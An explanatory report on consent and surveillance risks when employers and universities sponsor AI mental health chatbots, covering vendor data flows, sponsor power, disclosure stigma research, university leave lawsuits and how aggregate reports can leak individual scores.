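# Consent and Surveillance Risks in Employer- and University-Sponsored AI Mental Health Tools

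## What sponsored AI mental health tools are and who is involved

Sponsored AI mental health tools are chatbots that an employer or university pays for and offers to its staff or students, usually for free. People talk to them about stress, sleep, low mood, trouble with a partner or supervisor, and sometimes suicide. The employer or university is the sponsor, and the company that builds and runs the chatbot is the vendor. Users normally have no part in choosing the vendor or negotiating the contract.

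Long before chatbots, employers offered mental health support through employee assistance programs (EAPs), which are counseling and referral services they buy for their staff, usually from an outside provider. An EAP typically gives each employee a few free counseling sessions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Employers eye more behavioral health benefits in 2026*, which draws on a survey by the benefits consultancy Mercer, reports a median of six. Some employers now get a chatbot as part of their EAP, and others buy one separately.

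How users sign in affects what can later be linked to their names. The University of Houston (2025) lets students sign in to its chatbot with their ordinary university account. On its *AI Wellness Concierge* page, Wake Forest University instructs students to create an account with their university email. Students at the University of the Western Cape, in South Africa, instead scan a QR code or click a link, choose a pseudonym and never give an email address, according to EDUCAUSE's *How the University of the Western Cape Layers a Chatbot* (2026).

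These sign-in methods correspond to two different promises. Confidentiality means that the recipient knows who the user is but must not pass on what the user said, while anonymity means that the recipient cannot tell who the user is. Butler University, in Indiana, advertises "confidential" AI coaches and has students sign up with a Butler email, so it offers confidentiality at most. Users may take "confidential" to mean that no person is listening, which leaves open who can read the record. One Butler student liked the confidentiality because it meant "that I wasn't being vulnerable with a person or being judged."

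### The main kinds of tool

The simplest kind is a chatbot that works on its own. American Behavioral, an EAP company, added one called Tess to the program at Auburn University in Alabama. Staff text "Hi" to a phone number and get emotional support, coping exercises and check-ins. In its leaflet, *24/7 Wellbeing Support with Tess*, the company tells staff that Tess meets the requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

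Tess is an early example of a sponsored AI mental health tool. Wysa, a current example, is a chatbot developed in India and based on cognitive behavioral therapy. Its vendor sells it to universities, health services and other organizations. The University of the Western Cape introduced it in September 2023, and more than 5,000 students and 450 employees have taken it up. The average user had about seven sessions of 26 minutes each.

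Other tools are used alongside a human professional. Lyra Health, an American company that sells therapy and coaching to employers, began piloting a chatbot called Lyra AI in October 2025. The chatbot is intended for mild and moderate problems such as burnout, poor sleep and stress (Lyra Health, 2025). Clients use it between sessions with a human coach, and coaches work the AI conversations into those sessions, according to Lyra Health's *Building the Blueprint for AI-Enhanced Care* (2026). The coach, who knows the client by name, therefore also knows at least part of what the client typed, and Lyra presents this as an advantage of the design.

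Wayhaven is a chatbot designed for universities, and Houston, Butler and Wake Forest all offer it. *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The student picks one of four AI characters, including a Latinx student and a sports coach, then names a concern and a goal. The chatbot suggests a technique, has the student practice it, and helps draw up a plan. It also has information about the student's campus, including clubs, events and the counseling center. Wake Forest tells students that Wayhaven does not provide therapy, diagnosis or treatment.

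### Why sponsors buy them

Sponsors most readily cite a shortage of counselors as their reason for offering these tools. According to Mercer's *Has virtual been a gamechanger for behavioral health?* (2025), 49% of Americans live in areas without enough mental health workers. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues write that campus counseling centers are less able than ever to meet demand. Mowreader's *College campus counseling center usage and staffing*, however, reports from a survey of center directors that growth in demand has begun to taper, though staff remain under pressure. Chatbots do not necessarily shorten the wait for therapy. At the University of the Western Cape, the waiting list grew after the chatbot Wysa was introduced. The head of the counseling service calls this "a happy problem" because students who would never have asked for help now do.

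Employers often have the opposite problem, which is that few people use the service. Hughes and Attridge (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and The Roundtable*, surveyed EAP professionals in 25 countries about what AI might do for their programs. Round-the-clock access was chosen by 67%, and higher use by 53%. In Founder Reports' survey of 2,000 US workers, *Workers Are Skipping Their Company's Mental Health Benefits and Talking to AI*, 10.7% had ever used their employer's mental health benefits, while 42.6% had talked to a chatbot about work stress. Founder Reports is a business website that ran the survey itself, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

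Cost is another reason to sponsor these tools. Mercer's *Survey on Health and Benefit Strategies for 2027* projects that health benefits will cost 6.7% more per employee in 2026, the steepest increase since 2010. Young (2026), who leads the mental health practice at the consultancy WTW, points out in *AI in workplace mental health* that a chatbot can take on another user for very little money, while a counselor's hours are limited. Young adds that some employees may open up to software more easily than to a clinician.

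Finally, sponsors know that people will use some chatbot anyway. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, had turned to it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Houston's administrators made this argument openly when they bought Wayhaven. In *University Launches Wayhaven AI Coach to Complement Other Wellness Systems, Human Support* (Schafler), a student affairs official describes steering students toward safer tools as part of the university's responsibility. Houston also hired three more counselors for its colleges at the same time. The argument has some force, but it rests on safety alone, and the sponsored tool also differs from ChatGPT in that it comes from the student's university.

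### How common they are

Sponsored chatbots are still a minority benefit. In Mercer's newest survey, which covers 604 US employers and their plans for 2027, 11% had expanded their EAP to include AI chatbot therapy or coaching, compared with 39% for therapy by text message. A year earlier, 7% of large employers planned to offer a therapy or coaching chatbot in 2026. The share has probably grown, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the earlier figure covers plans among organizations with 500 or more staff, while the later one covers additions to EAPs in a survey that also included smaller firms.

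Only 5% of the employee assistance program professionals Hughes and Attridge surveyed in the winter of 2024–25 said their organization used chatbots as virtual counselors, though another 43% thought it might. Business Group on Health's *2026 Employer Well-being Strategy Survey* (2026) likewise describes AI as an emerging part of well-being programs.

Vendors report much larger numbers, but these measure something different. By its own count, Lyra Health reaches more than 20 million people through employers. That figure covers all its services, and an earlier announcement described it as the number of people to whom those services are "available." It does not show how many of them have used Lyra AI.

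### Whether they help

The Wayhaven trial is small, but it is the most direct test of a campus tool now in use. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues recruited students with raised anxiety or depression scores at one public university in New Jersey. Fifty had at least one conversation with Wayhaven and could then use it as they liked for a week. Students averaged two sessions. Mean anxiety fell from 14.0 to 11.1 after the first session and to 9.8 a week later. Mean depression did not change after the first session but fell from 13.5 to 10.2 by the end of the week, when 41 students were still responding.

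The trial had no control group, and the researchers accept that they cannot credit the chatbot with the improvement. A control group was especially important here because people who join a study when they feel bad tend to feel somewhat better a week later whatever they do. Five of the seven authors work for Wayhaven or sit on its advisory board. The paper also contains reporting errors, such as a highest starting anxiety score of 23 on a questionnaire with a maximum of 21. The trial does show that 65% of the students were satisfied with the chatbot at the end of the week, although only about a third would have chosen it over alternatives such as the counseling center.

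Later trials have comparison groups. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use an app called Flourish or wait six weeks. Two of its authors work for the vendor. A waiting list can only show whether an app is better than nothing, so a trial by Anat Schoshani and colleagues, published in April 2026, compared a conversational AI with face-to-face group therapy for distressed university students. After 12 weeks the AI group had lower anxiety, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Even so, the investigators see such tools mainly as an addition to care or an early step before it (Psychiatric News, *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*).

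*Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), lists unproven effectiveness as a challenge and reports that the Food and Drug Administration has not authorized any AI chatbot for mental health care. Some of these tools probably ease mild anxiety for some students over a few weeks. The evidence for employees is thinner, and results for one chatbot can't be assumed to apply to another.

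### One message, from typing to storage

Suppose an employee opens Wysa through a link from work and types, "I'm dreading my review with Karen on Monday." A reader can trace that message using Wysa's privacy policy, which the company first issued in 2017 and last revised in June 2026, and its January 2026 list of outside service providers.

Some parties are involved before the employee types anything. If the sponsor supplied the employee's email address, a company called Branch.io may have used it to create the link. One Wysa service instead sends people through the sponsor's own login page. The sponsor's system checks who they are and passes Wysa an encrypted code, which Wysa turns into a random identifier, so Wysa need not learn their names. However, the sponsor's system could in principle keep a record of the login.

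The message then travels to Wysa's servers, which run on Amazon's cloud with a database from MongoDB. Cloudflare, a network security company, handles the phone's internet address, which Wysa says it never links to conversations. If the employee had written in Spanish, a translation company would also have received the text.

Next, software on Wysa's servers checks the message for personal details. If it finds any, the app asks the user to reword the message before sending it on. The software might catch a name like "Karen" but would probably miss "my review on Monday", even though a manager who read that might guess who wrote it.

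Automatic safety filters then check the message, and only messages that pass go to OpenAI, whose large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) helps write the reply and classify the conversation for risk. Wysa also sends OpenAI summaries of the user's earlier chats. Under Wysa's arrangement, OpenAI does not store any of this data or train on it. According to the June policy, this processing takes place in Europe, but the January list gives the location as the United States. The arrangement may have changed between the two documents, but a user who checked only the list would be wrong about where the data is processed.

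The reply passes through the same kind of filter, and if it fails, Wysa sends a prewritten answer instead. Wysa then stores the conversation, with personal identifiers removed, for up to ten years after the user's last update, unless the law or the sponsor's contract sets another period. The user can delete the conversation sooner with a "reset my data" button.

Wysa tells users that no real person can listen in on the chatbot. However, its staff frequently check the model's replies, and a reply about dreading a review, for example, reveals a fair amount of the user's message. If the sponsor has also bought human coaching, the coach receives the chatbot conversations unless the user turns sharing off. Another version connects users with the sponsor's own clinician or well-being adviser, who may also have access to the conversations. Wysa may have to give data to courts, police or insurers,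 and a company that bought Wysa could take over the records. The sponsor receives statistics about its users as a group, and Wysa may notify the sponsor if the chatbot detects an apparent emergency.

In its Apple App Store listing for *Wayhaven*, Storymine discloses that it may collect what users write and their contact details, and link both to their identity.

Data protection law divides responsibility for personal data between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. Wysa calls itself the controller where it sets the purpose and the processor where it acts at the direction of the user's institution, so its role can change from one contract to the next while the chatbot looks the same. When Wysa is the processor, the employer or university has the final say over the data.

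Sponsorship raises four questions. How much power does the sponsor have over the user? What can it learn about the user, both in ordinary use and in a crisis? Does the user's consent mean much when the sponsor controls their salary or degree? And do users withhold their most serious problems if they suspect the sponsor might find out?

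## The sponsor's power over the person who uses the tool

An employer can stop an employee's salary, but the most an unhappy employee can usually do in return is quit. This imbalance is called power asymmetry. It exists when a sponsor can seriously harm a user, the user can do little harm in return, and the user would lose a great deal by leaving. All three conditions are necessary. For example, a gym can cancel a membership at any time, but it has little power over members who can join another gym the next day.

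Knowing more than someone is different from having power over them. A mechanic knows far more about an engine than the customer does, but the customer can go to another garage. An employer could publish its whole contract with a chatbot vendor, including every rule for raising an alert, and would still decide who gets promoted next month. A clearer privacy notice therefore gives employees more information without reducing the employer's power over them.

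Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* They asked 15 people, including managers, lawyers, software developers and a union organizer, to discuss an imaginary app that tracks employees' wellbeing through their work devices and a wearable sensor. Participants said employers have power because workers need to earn a living and, in the United States, because many people get health insurance through their job. The study presents workers' ignorance of their rights as a consequence of that power. The union organizer said that workers have heard of HIPAA and wrongly think it applies to their employer.

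The vendor of a sponsored chatbot holds the conversations but cannot dismiss users or withhold their degrees. The sponsor has that power but does not ordinarily read what users type. In sponsor notification, the vendor tells the sponsor about a crisis in a way that identifies the user. The sponsor then has both this information and power over the user.

### What each sponsor controls

Employers decide pay, promotion and dismissal. They can also require a fitness-for-duty examination, in which a clinician judges whether an employee can work safely, and keep the employee off the job until the result comes back. Some of this power outlasts the job, because the next employer may ask for a reference. Much of it requires no formal decision. Koustuv Saha, who worked on the focus groups, points out in The Fulcrum's *Why Workplace Wellbeing AI Needs a New Ethics of Consent* that managers also control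 workloads and evaluations, so even turning down an optional wellbeing tool can feel risky.

A university controls enrollment and can impose a leave of absence. Students depend on enrollment for a room, a scholarship, health insurance, a campus job and, if they are international students, the right to stay in the country. A student in a dormitory who has to leave may lose home, doctor and income together, while most people who lose a job do not immediately lose their housing.

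Scholarships give the university, or whoever funds the student, more power over the student. A former social work student at California State University, Northridge complained of being forced out of a federally funded scholarship program because of mental health. The case was settled in mediation for more than $230,000, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *During Mental Health Awareness Month, Civil Rights Department Mediation Results in $230K+* (2024). Los Angeles County and two universities had to rewrite their policies.

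### What happens to people who disclose

Researchers can measure how employers react to a mental health disclosure by sending them invented job applications that are otherwise equivalent. *The mark of mental health problems* (2021) reports an experiment in which 699 Norwegian employers each received two applications, one of which attributed a past break in employment to mental health problems. The applicant who disclosed these problems was about 27% less likely to get an interview and 22% less likely to get any positive reply. *The stigma of mental illness in the labor market* (Hipes, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) also found discrimination in an American field experiment with a sample of 635. The law offers limited help because, as Hipes (2016) notes in *Job applicants with a history of mental illness suffer in the labor market*, it can be close to impossible to punish an employer for discrimination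 that the employer may not have intended.

In a Belgian experiment, applicants who mentioned a past depression did no worse on average than applicants who left a year out of work unexplained. For *First Depressed, Then Discriminated Against?*, Baert, De Visschere and colleagues (2014) sent pairs of applications to 304 vacancies. Both applicants had been out of work for a year, which one attributed to a severe depression, now over, and the other did not explain. In 16 cases only the applicant who mentioned depression got an interview, and in another 16 only the other applicant did. An unexplained year without work also puts employers off, so they may find the two about equally off-putting. The result therefore doesn't show that employers are indifferent to depression.

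The Norwegian result looks more typical. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, in *Disability discrimination in hiring*, reviewed 69 experiments on various disabilities, published between 1972 and January 2025, and found significant gaps in callbacks, though their size varied with the applicant and the job. Some employers openly say they discriminate. In a survey by the Australian HR Institute, 32% of respondents would not consider hiring someone with a history of mental illness, up from 25% a year earlier (Education Today's *Mental Health Issues Disqualify Almost Half Job Candidates* (2026)). The bias was milder in an experiment described in The Psychologist, a British magazine. Evaluators thought candidates who had posted about anxiety or depression were less emotionally stable and less conscientious, but expected them to do the job just as well.

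Employees who use a sponsored chatbot already have a job, so promotion and dismissal concern them more directly than hiring. In *De nasleep van burn-out* ("The aftermath of burnout"), Sterkens, Baert and Derous (2025) asked about 400 people with management experience in the United States and Britain to rate fictional candidates for an internal promotion from 0 to 10. A past absence for burnout lowered a candidate's rating by about 2.5 points. A good performance review raised it by only about 1 point and did not reduce the penalty for burnout.

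In another of their experiments, about 200 Americans with management experience each read 26 employee profiles and rated how likely they were to pick each person for dismissal in a reorganization. A burnout absence raised the rating by a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but absences for physical illness, an accident or parental leave did not.

These managers said what they would do, and their real decisions may differ. Sterkens and colleagues also accept that burnout symptoms can last for years, which makes it hard to tell prejudice from a fair judgment about the work. The experiments concern a past illness that the employee has disclosed, while a chatbot alert concerns a possible current crisis. An alert could do less damage if only one discreet person in human resources sees it, or much more if the employee's manager receives it and it contains the word "suicide". These studies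 tested neither case. Still, employees have reasonable grounds to fear that an alert could hurt their chances of promotion.

Many people tell their employer anyway. Sterkens and colleagues surveyed 325 people in Flanders who had gone back to work after burnout. Of those who returned to the same employer, 96% had been open about their burnout. A long sick leave is hard to hide, so some may have had little choice about whether to tell, but they could still choose their words. When a tool notifies the sponsor, the user loses control over both whether the sponsor is told and how.

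### Compulsory leave at Stanford and Yale

Two American lawsuits describe in more detail what a university may do when it learns that a student is at risk. In May 2018, a coalition of student groups and several students sued Stanford, alleging that it put students with mental health disabilities on leave without first looking for ways to keep them on campus, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mental Health & Wellness Coalition v. Stanford University*. The judge refused to dismiss the case but did not let it proceed as a class action. The parties settled in September 2019 before any court decided whether the allegations were true, and Stanford admitted no liability.

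Disability Rights Advocates' *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) contains the leave policy that Stanford adopted. The dean of students may impose leave for a significant risk to health or safety, or for severe disruption, but only if no reasonable accommodation would reduce the problem enough. Before deciding, the dean must consult the disability office, give the student written reasons and invite a reply. An administrator with no part in the decision answers the student's questions. Students who choose voluntary leave instead have two business days to change their minds.

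A chatbot alert could start this process, because the policy allows the dean to hear about a student from residence staff, an academic adviser, the threat assessment team or any other source. If the student then refuses to release medical information, the dean may proceed with the information already on file. For a student who has never seen a campus counselor, the alert might make up most of that information.

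Yale's rules were harsher, according to the students. Two students and Elis for Rachael, a group formed after a first-year student's suicide in 2021, sued the university in November 2022. In the Bazelon Center's *Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), they alleged that officials pressed students in crisis to withdraw "voluntarily" by warning that Yale would otherwise withdraw them involuntarily. Yale withdrew one plaintiff, Hannah Neves, while she was in the hospital. She learned of it after her discharge, from an email that gave her 72 hours to leave campus (Connecticut Public, 2022).

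Yale's written policy gave students who withdrew 48 hours to move out. Those who withdrew more than 15 days into the term lost their health insurance within 30 days and forfeited at least a quarter, and sometimes all, of what they had paid for the term. They needed permission to visit campus and could not re-enroll for one or two full terms after the one they had left, even if their doctor thought they were ready sooner. To return, they had to submit letters of support and persuade Yale that they had been "constructively occupied."

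Yale maintained that it had complied with the law (Times Higher Education's *Yale lawsuit signals US struggles on mental health exclusions*). It began changing its rules in January 2023, and the court approved a settlement on August 28, 2023 (Vladeck, Raskin & Clark's *Elis For Rachael Inc. v. Yale University*). The Bazelon Center's *Elis for Rachael v. Yale University Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* (2023) lists the new terms. Students with urgent medical needs can ask to study part-time. Those on leave can buy Yale health insurance for up to a year and keep most of their access to campus, and they no longer lose their campus jobs, according to The New York Times' *At Yale a Surge of Activism Forced Changes in Mental Health Policies* (2023). Yale must explain its decisions in writing, and students can appeal them.

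Both universities can still impose leave. The settlements made it less harmful for a student when the university learns of a crisis, and they gave the student more chance to argue. They did much less to limit what the university learns. The Yale Daily News' *Elis for Rachael reaches settlement with University following mental health discrimination lawsuit* (2023) reports that the group planned to keep lobbying for medical privacy, among other causes.

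### When the carer is also the judge

Some of the Yale students said that the people treating them, as well as administrators, pressured them to leave. Brian Spence alleged that university officials and hospital doctors used almost identical words to urge him to withdraw. Nicolette Mántica, in the hospital after harming herself, alleged that an administrator from Yale's health service told her she would be "a liability to the university" if anything happened to her (Today). Patients expect people in these roles to act for them, but these people were also protecting the institution that would decide the patients' future.

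Occupational physicians have long faced this problem, because an employer pays them to examine its employees and their opinion can lead to an employee losing the job. The profession's main safeguard is to limit what the employer is told. Under the code of the International Commission on Occupational Health, the physician tells the employer whether the person is fit for the work and what limits or adjustments are necessary, but not the diagnosis. The physician should also explain the purpose of the examination beforehand, so that the employee doesn't mistake an assessment for treatment.

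Military psychiatrists face a sharper conflict, since they treat soldiers whom a commander may be about to send into combat. US Defense Department rules set a presumption that clinicians will not tell a commander about a service member's mental health care, with exceptions such as a serious risk of suicide or violence, danger to a mission, and admission to a hospital. In those cases the clinician should share only what the purpose requires, but that can include the diagnosis and treatment plan, which is much more than an occupational physician would normally tell a civilian employer.

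Stanford and Yale chose a third safeguard, giving the two jobs to different people. Yale now has a dean who helps students through the leave process in a "non-evaluative role," according to the fact sheet, and Stanford has its neutral administrator. This helps students understand what is happening to them, though the dean and the administrator still work for their universities.

A chatbot vendor could adopt all of these safeguards. It could tell the sponsor only that someone needs help at a given location, withhold the conversation, and send alerts to a clinician with no say over grades or promotions. These safeguards would be difficult to enforce, however. A physician who betrays a patient's confidence can lose their license, but a chatbot has no license. Unless a licensed clinician handles the alert, the user depends on the vendor's contract with the sponsor and on data protection law.

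### How far the power reaches

The definition fits an ordinary salaried employee easily. It fits some other people less well.

A union weakens the employer's power considerably, because its members can pressure the employer through a strike or a formal grievance, and many union contracts allow dismissal only for good cause. But a mental health crisis is private, and a worker who fights a decision based on one may have to describe it to a union representative and then to an arbitrator. Workers can also turn to the US labor board, but the union organizer in Chowdhary and colleagues' study called it slow and bureaucratic, and said that companies had little to lose there.

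A specialist whom the company can't easily replace is in a stronger position, because her leaving would hurt the employer and she would soon find other work. Consistent with this, Baert and colleagues found that applicants who disclosed depression did worse in low-skilled jobs than in high-skilled ones, where Flemish employers had more trouble finding staff. The employer may have hardly any more power over pay than such a specialist does. Airline pilots and surgeons are exceptions, however scarce their skills, because once one employer formally questions their fitness, every other employer in the field may doubt it too.

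How exposed contractors are depends a lot on how many clients they have. A contractor with five clients can drop one, but a contractor with only one may be more exposed than an employee, because the client can let the contract run out without dismissing anyone or giving a reason. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study made a related point about dependence, saying that sharing health data would worry her less at a nonprofit that gave her few benefits anyway.

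International students are the most exposed to the sponsor's power. A US student visa normally requires full-time study, and a student who withdraws with the university's approval has 15 days to leave the country. Yale's new part-time option helps them less, because immigration rules allow a reduced course load for illness for no more than 12 months in total. Neves was an international student, according to The Day's *Yale University sued over student mental health policies*. A student in her position could lose her university place, her treatment and her right to live in the US through one administrative decision, and she has almost no way to hold the university accountable if that decision is bad.

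### The sponsor's position

Sponsors do not necessarily want to use their power against people in distress. A university that houses thousands of 19-year-olds has good reason to worry about suicide, and some students need more care than a campus can give. Stanford's policy describes compulsory leave as rare and intended for such students. US authorities have accepted the practice within limits. JD Supra, a legal news site, concludes from a federal settlement with the University of Tennessee that a university may have a mandatory leave policy for students at serious risk of harming themselves if it writes and applies the policy carefully.

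Sponsors also face liability if they ignore a risk they know about. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university must take reasonable steps to protect a student when it actually knows of a recent suicide attempt or of stated plans for suicide, but found that MIT had no such duty in that case. Under this kind of rule, a sponsor that receives an alert has to act on it, and may find it safest for itself to send the student home. The rule also gives sponsors a reason to avoid receiving alerts, since without them they may never acquire the knowledge that creates the duty.

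English employment law gives employers a reason to offer help without asking who uses it. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer offering confidential counseling, with referral to treatment, is unlikely to be in breach of its duty of care over stress at work. Later judges have made clear that such a service does not excuse an employer who leaves someone with an impossible workload.

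Employers vary in how much employee data they ask for. Smriti Joshi, chief psychologist at Wysa, says in Welcome to the Jungle's *Wellbeing washing* (2024) that the company has lost business by refusing to hand over employees' personal data. Joshi has a commercial interest in saying so, but she is also admitting that some buyers want the data. She makes an exception to the refusal when a user is at risk of harm. She says Wysa's most committed clients judge the chatbot by how many people use it, how much they use it and whether their wellbeing improves, and don't pry into individuals' data.

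## What a sponsor can learn without being notified of a crisis

Most people who use a sponsored chatbot will never trigger a crisis alert. Their employer or university can still learn about them from the service's routine operation, even if it never asks for anyone's data.

Surveillance here means the systematic collection of information that a powerful party can use to judge or steer individuals. The stated purpose doesn't matter, because data tend to outlast it. For example, a company that records when employees last opened an app so that it can cancel unused licenses will still have those dates when it decides whom to lay off. Software that reads employees' moods from their faces, which EU law mostly bans at work, counts as surveillance. So does an ordinary payroll file, which is a drawback of such a broad definition. But the term describes only what the sponsor is able to do, and some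 surveillance is justified.

Care, like surveillance, involves collecting personal information, but the person who collects it uses it to help the user and has no say over the user's pay or grades. A Lyra coach who reads a client's chatbot conversation before their next session is providing care, but forwarding that conversation to the client's manager would be surveillance. Service statistics, such as 300 employees having 2,100 conversations in March, describe how the service is used rather than the individuals using it. They stop being harmless when the group is so small that a reader can work out who is in it.

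### Eligibility files and logins

Under Lyra Health's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in September, an employer may send Lyra each person's name, employee ID and date of birth so that Lyra can confirm who is entitled to use its tool. The employer may also send a home address and phone number in case Lyra has to send emergency help, and gender, marital status, education level, job title and department, which Lyra uses to break down its usage reports. The employer learns nothing by sending information it already has, but these last details make it possible to report on small groups, such as women in the legal department, of whom there may be only four.

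Stanford's wellness program for staff, which is not a chatbot, illustrates how much personal information a login can transmit. According to Stanford University's *Privacy Notice* (2025), employees reach the program's website through the university's single sign-on. Personify Health, the outside company that runs the site, automatically receives their name, date of birth, department, hire date and union status, among other details.

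Some vendors give employers the names of users. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation reported that Headspace for Work, the employer version of the Headspace meditation app, had a dashboard showing employers the first and last name of everyone who had registered, when they registered and when they last used the app. Headspace said that employers needed this to reassign unused subscriptions and could not see what anyone did in the app. Its competitor Calm gave employers only group figures, such as the most popular content and times of day. Headspace may have changed its dashboard since then, but Calm's example suggests that a vendor can sell to employers without naming users.

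### Completion records

Some employers pay staff to finish a wellness program, so they need to know who finished. Lyra may therefore give the employer the name, email address and completion status of people enrolled in its wellness programs. At Stanford, staff earn credit for activities that include lifestyle coaching, and the university passes their name, employee ID, an activity code and the completion date to Personify Health. A completion record contains nothing the person said, but the name of the activity can be revealing. Few people would mind their employer knowing that they finished a course on sleep, but more would mind if the course was about cutting down on drinking.

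Lyra promises not to give employers what clients provide in intake forms, assessments or sessions with a coach or therapist, unless the client authorizes it or the disclosure is "permitted under applicable laws." That exception is wide, because the law permits many disclosures that it does not require. Lyra also doesn't mention conversations with Lyra AI in this promise, though it may count them as part of coaching. Some employers negotiate stricter terms, and Lyra advises employees to ask their benefits or human resources department about them, but asking could reveal an interest in the service that an employee wants to keep private.

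### Aggregate reports

Sponsors more commonly receive aggregate reports, which give statistics about a group without naming anyone. Lyra's reports can cover how employees use the service and whether they get better. Vendors usually set a minimum group size so that a report can't describe just one or two people. Kyan Health, which sells a mental health app to employers, set a minimum of 10 people and a standard of 30 in its 2022 privacy policy, and promised never to share data about individuals.

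A minimum group size of 10 does not always protect individual scores. Suppose that twelve people in a department use a chatbot that scores depression from 0 to 27, and the vendor reports an average of 8.0, for a total of 12 × 8.0 = 96. One person then leaves, the other eleven scores stay the same, and the next report gives an average of 7.0, for a total of 11 × 7.0 = 77. Anyone who sees both reports and knows who left can work out that this person scored 96 − 77 = 19, which is one point short of severe depression on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire with this range.

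Statisticians call this differencing. It works equally well when someone joins the group, which is worse for the user because they still work for the employer.

In real data, the other eleven people's scores may also change between the two reports. If each had improved by one point, the employer would still calculate 19, but the true score would be 8. The employer would then believe that a mildly troubled person was seriously depressed, which could do that person as much harm as a correct guess. The employer also has to know whose data dropped out. That is easy when someone quits the company, but when someone only stops using the chatbot, the employer would need something like Headspace's list of names and dates.

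The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has proposed a way to test for such leaks. It adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation on July 7, 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft's three criteria, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer anything specific and meaningful about them. The differencing example fails the third criterion, inference. To illustrate isolation, the law firm Freshfields describes an office where many people work in finance and many leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one person does both.

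Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) explains that, under the guidelines, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what else each holds. An employer has staff lists, start dates and sick leave records, so it may be able to identify people in a report it paid for even if a stranger could not.

### Ways to prevent differencing

The simplest protection is to report only on larger groups, which works mainly because vendors round their averages. In the example, averages rounded to one decimal place reveal both totals exactly, because individual scores are whole numbers and only one total fits each average. Some other averages for groups of twelve and eleven fit two neighboring totals, but the missing score is still uncertain by no more than a point or two. With 31 and 30 users, the same rounding leaves it uncertain by about three points in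 either direction, and with 100 and 99 users by about ten. However, small departments get no report, and a company with 25 employees never gets one.

Vendors can also round more coarsely. If the reports in the example had given averages of 8 and 7 instead of 8.0 and 7.0, the missing score could have been anything from 8 to 27. But the employer might then miss a real improvement of half a point.

*10 is the safest number that there's ever been* traces the usual minimum of ten to some simulations that a team at the UK's Office for National Statistics ran on random data in the early 2000s. The team found that opportunities for differencing fell very quickly once the minimum rose above five or six, so ten seemed very safe. The analysis, which has since been lost, concerned how often such opportunities arise, so the example above is consistent with it.

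Fixed reporting periods also make it harder to work out one person's score by comparing reports. If the vendor reports once a year on a set date, and the employer cannot request a new report whenever someone leaves, several people will usually have joined or left between reports, and the difference between the reports will combine their scores. If only one person has left, the employer can still find that person's score by subtraction. With annual reports, an employer that reorganizes a department in February may also have to wait until December to learn how employees responded.

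With suppression, the vendor withholds any figure that would expose someone when combined with another figure. Companies that run staff surveys already do this. HR Instruments counts the answers of very small groups, typically fewer than three people, in the company's overall results but leaves them out of the team reports. Suppression leaves gaps in the tables. Culture Amp's *Confidentiality protections in reporting* leaves the employer, as the customer, to balance extra protection against more useful reports, so the employer decides how well its staff are protected from it.

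The most rigorous protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each figure. One person can change the total by up to 27 points, so the noise has to be about that large to hide whether someone is in the group. Noise of 27 points shifts the average by 0.09 for 300 users but by 2.25 for twelve, which could make a small department's distress seem to double or disappear over a few months. The vendor must also limit the number of reports, because an employer that received many could average the noise away. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains that any published statistic leaks some information about the people behind it.

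One report a year, with averages rounded to whole numbers for groups of at least 30, would show most employers whether the service was worth paying for while hiding nearly all individual scores. Adding random noise to the averages makes most sense for large employers and universities, where it barely reduces accuracy.

### Work devices and workplace assistants

An employer can bypass the vendor if the employee uses a work computer. The Mozilla Foundation notes that employers can record how often people type on such a computer and which sites they visit, and that using the company's internet can expose some of this too. Encryption normally prevents the network's operator from reading the conversation but not from seeing which service the device contacted. Employees can avoid this by using their own phone on mobile data. This is harder for students in dormitories, whose home internet is the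 university's network.

Other employees confide in a general-purpose assistant that their employer supplies for work. Some of the workers who told Founder Reports they had talked to a chatbot about work stress may have used the one on their work account. Microsoft logs prompts and replies in Copilot Chat on work and school accounts, and the organization's IT administrator can view these logs with search and audit tools.

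An administrator can see from Copilot's basic audit record who used it, when, where, and which files it drew on. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), the record omits the wording of conversations, which Microsoft stores separately for legal searches and for checks on whether staff follow company rules. Employers can also capture prompts and replies from ChatGPT Enterprise in Microsoft's audit system. But system administrators told the Mozilla Foundation that ordinary managers can't open other people's ChatGPT conversations unless the user shares them.

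Nobody will read most conversations with the office assistant. Someone is most likely to search them during a grievance, a disciplinary case or a lawsuit, when the employee has the most reason to be distressed and the most to lose. The minimum group sizes in a mental health vendor's contract don't protect these conversations. An employee who wants to talk about a breakdown is therefore probably safer with a sponsored mental health chatbot than with the office assistant, which is a good reason for sponsors to offer one.

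### When the vendor is sold

A vendor's records can also pass to a new owner. Lyra's policy allows it to transfer users' information in a merger, sale or bankruptcy, and the clause doesn't require the buyer to follow the same policy. How much a buyer gets depends on how much the vendor has kept. New America's *How AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information* (2024) found that some apps kept data for only 15 days and others for as long as ten years.

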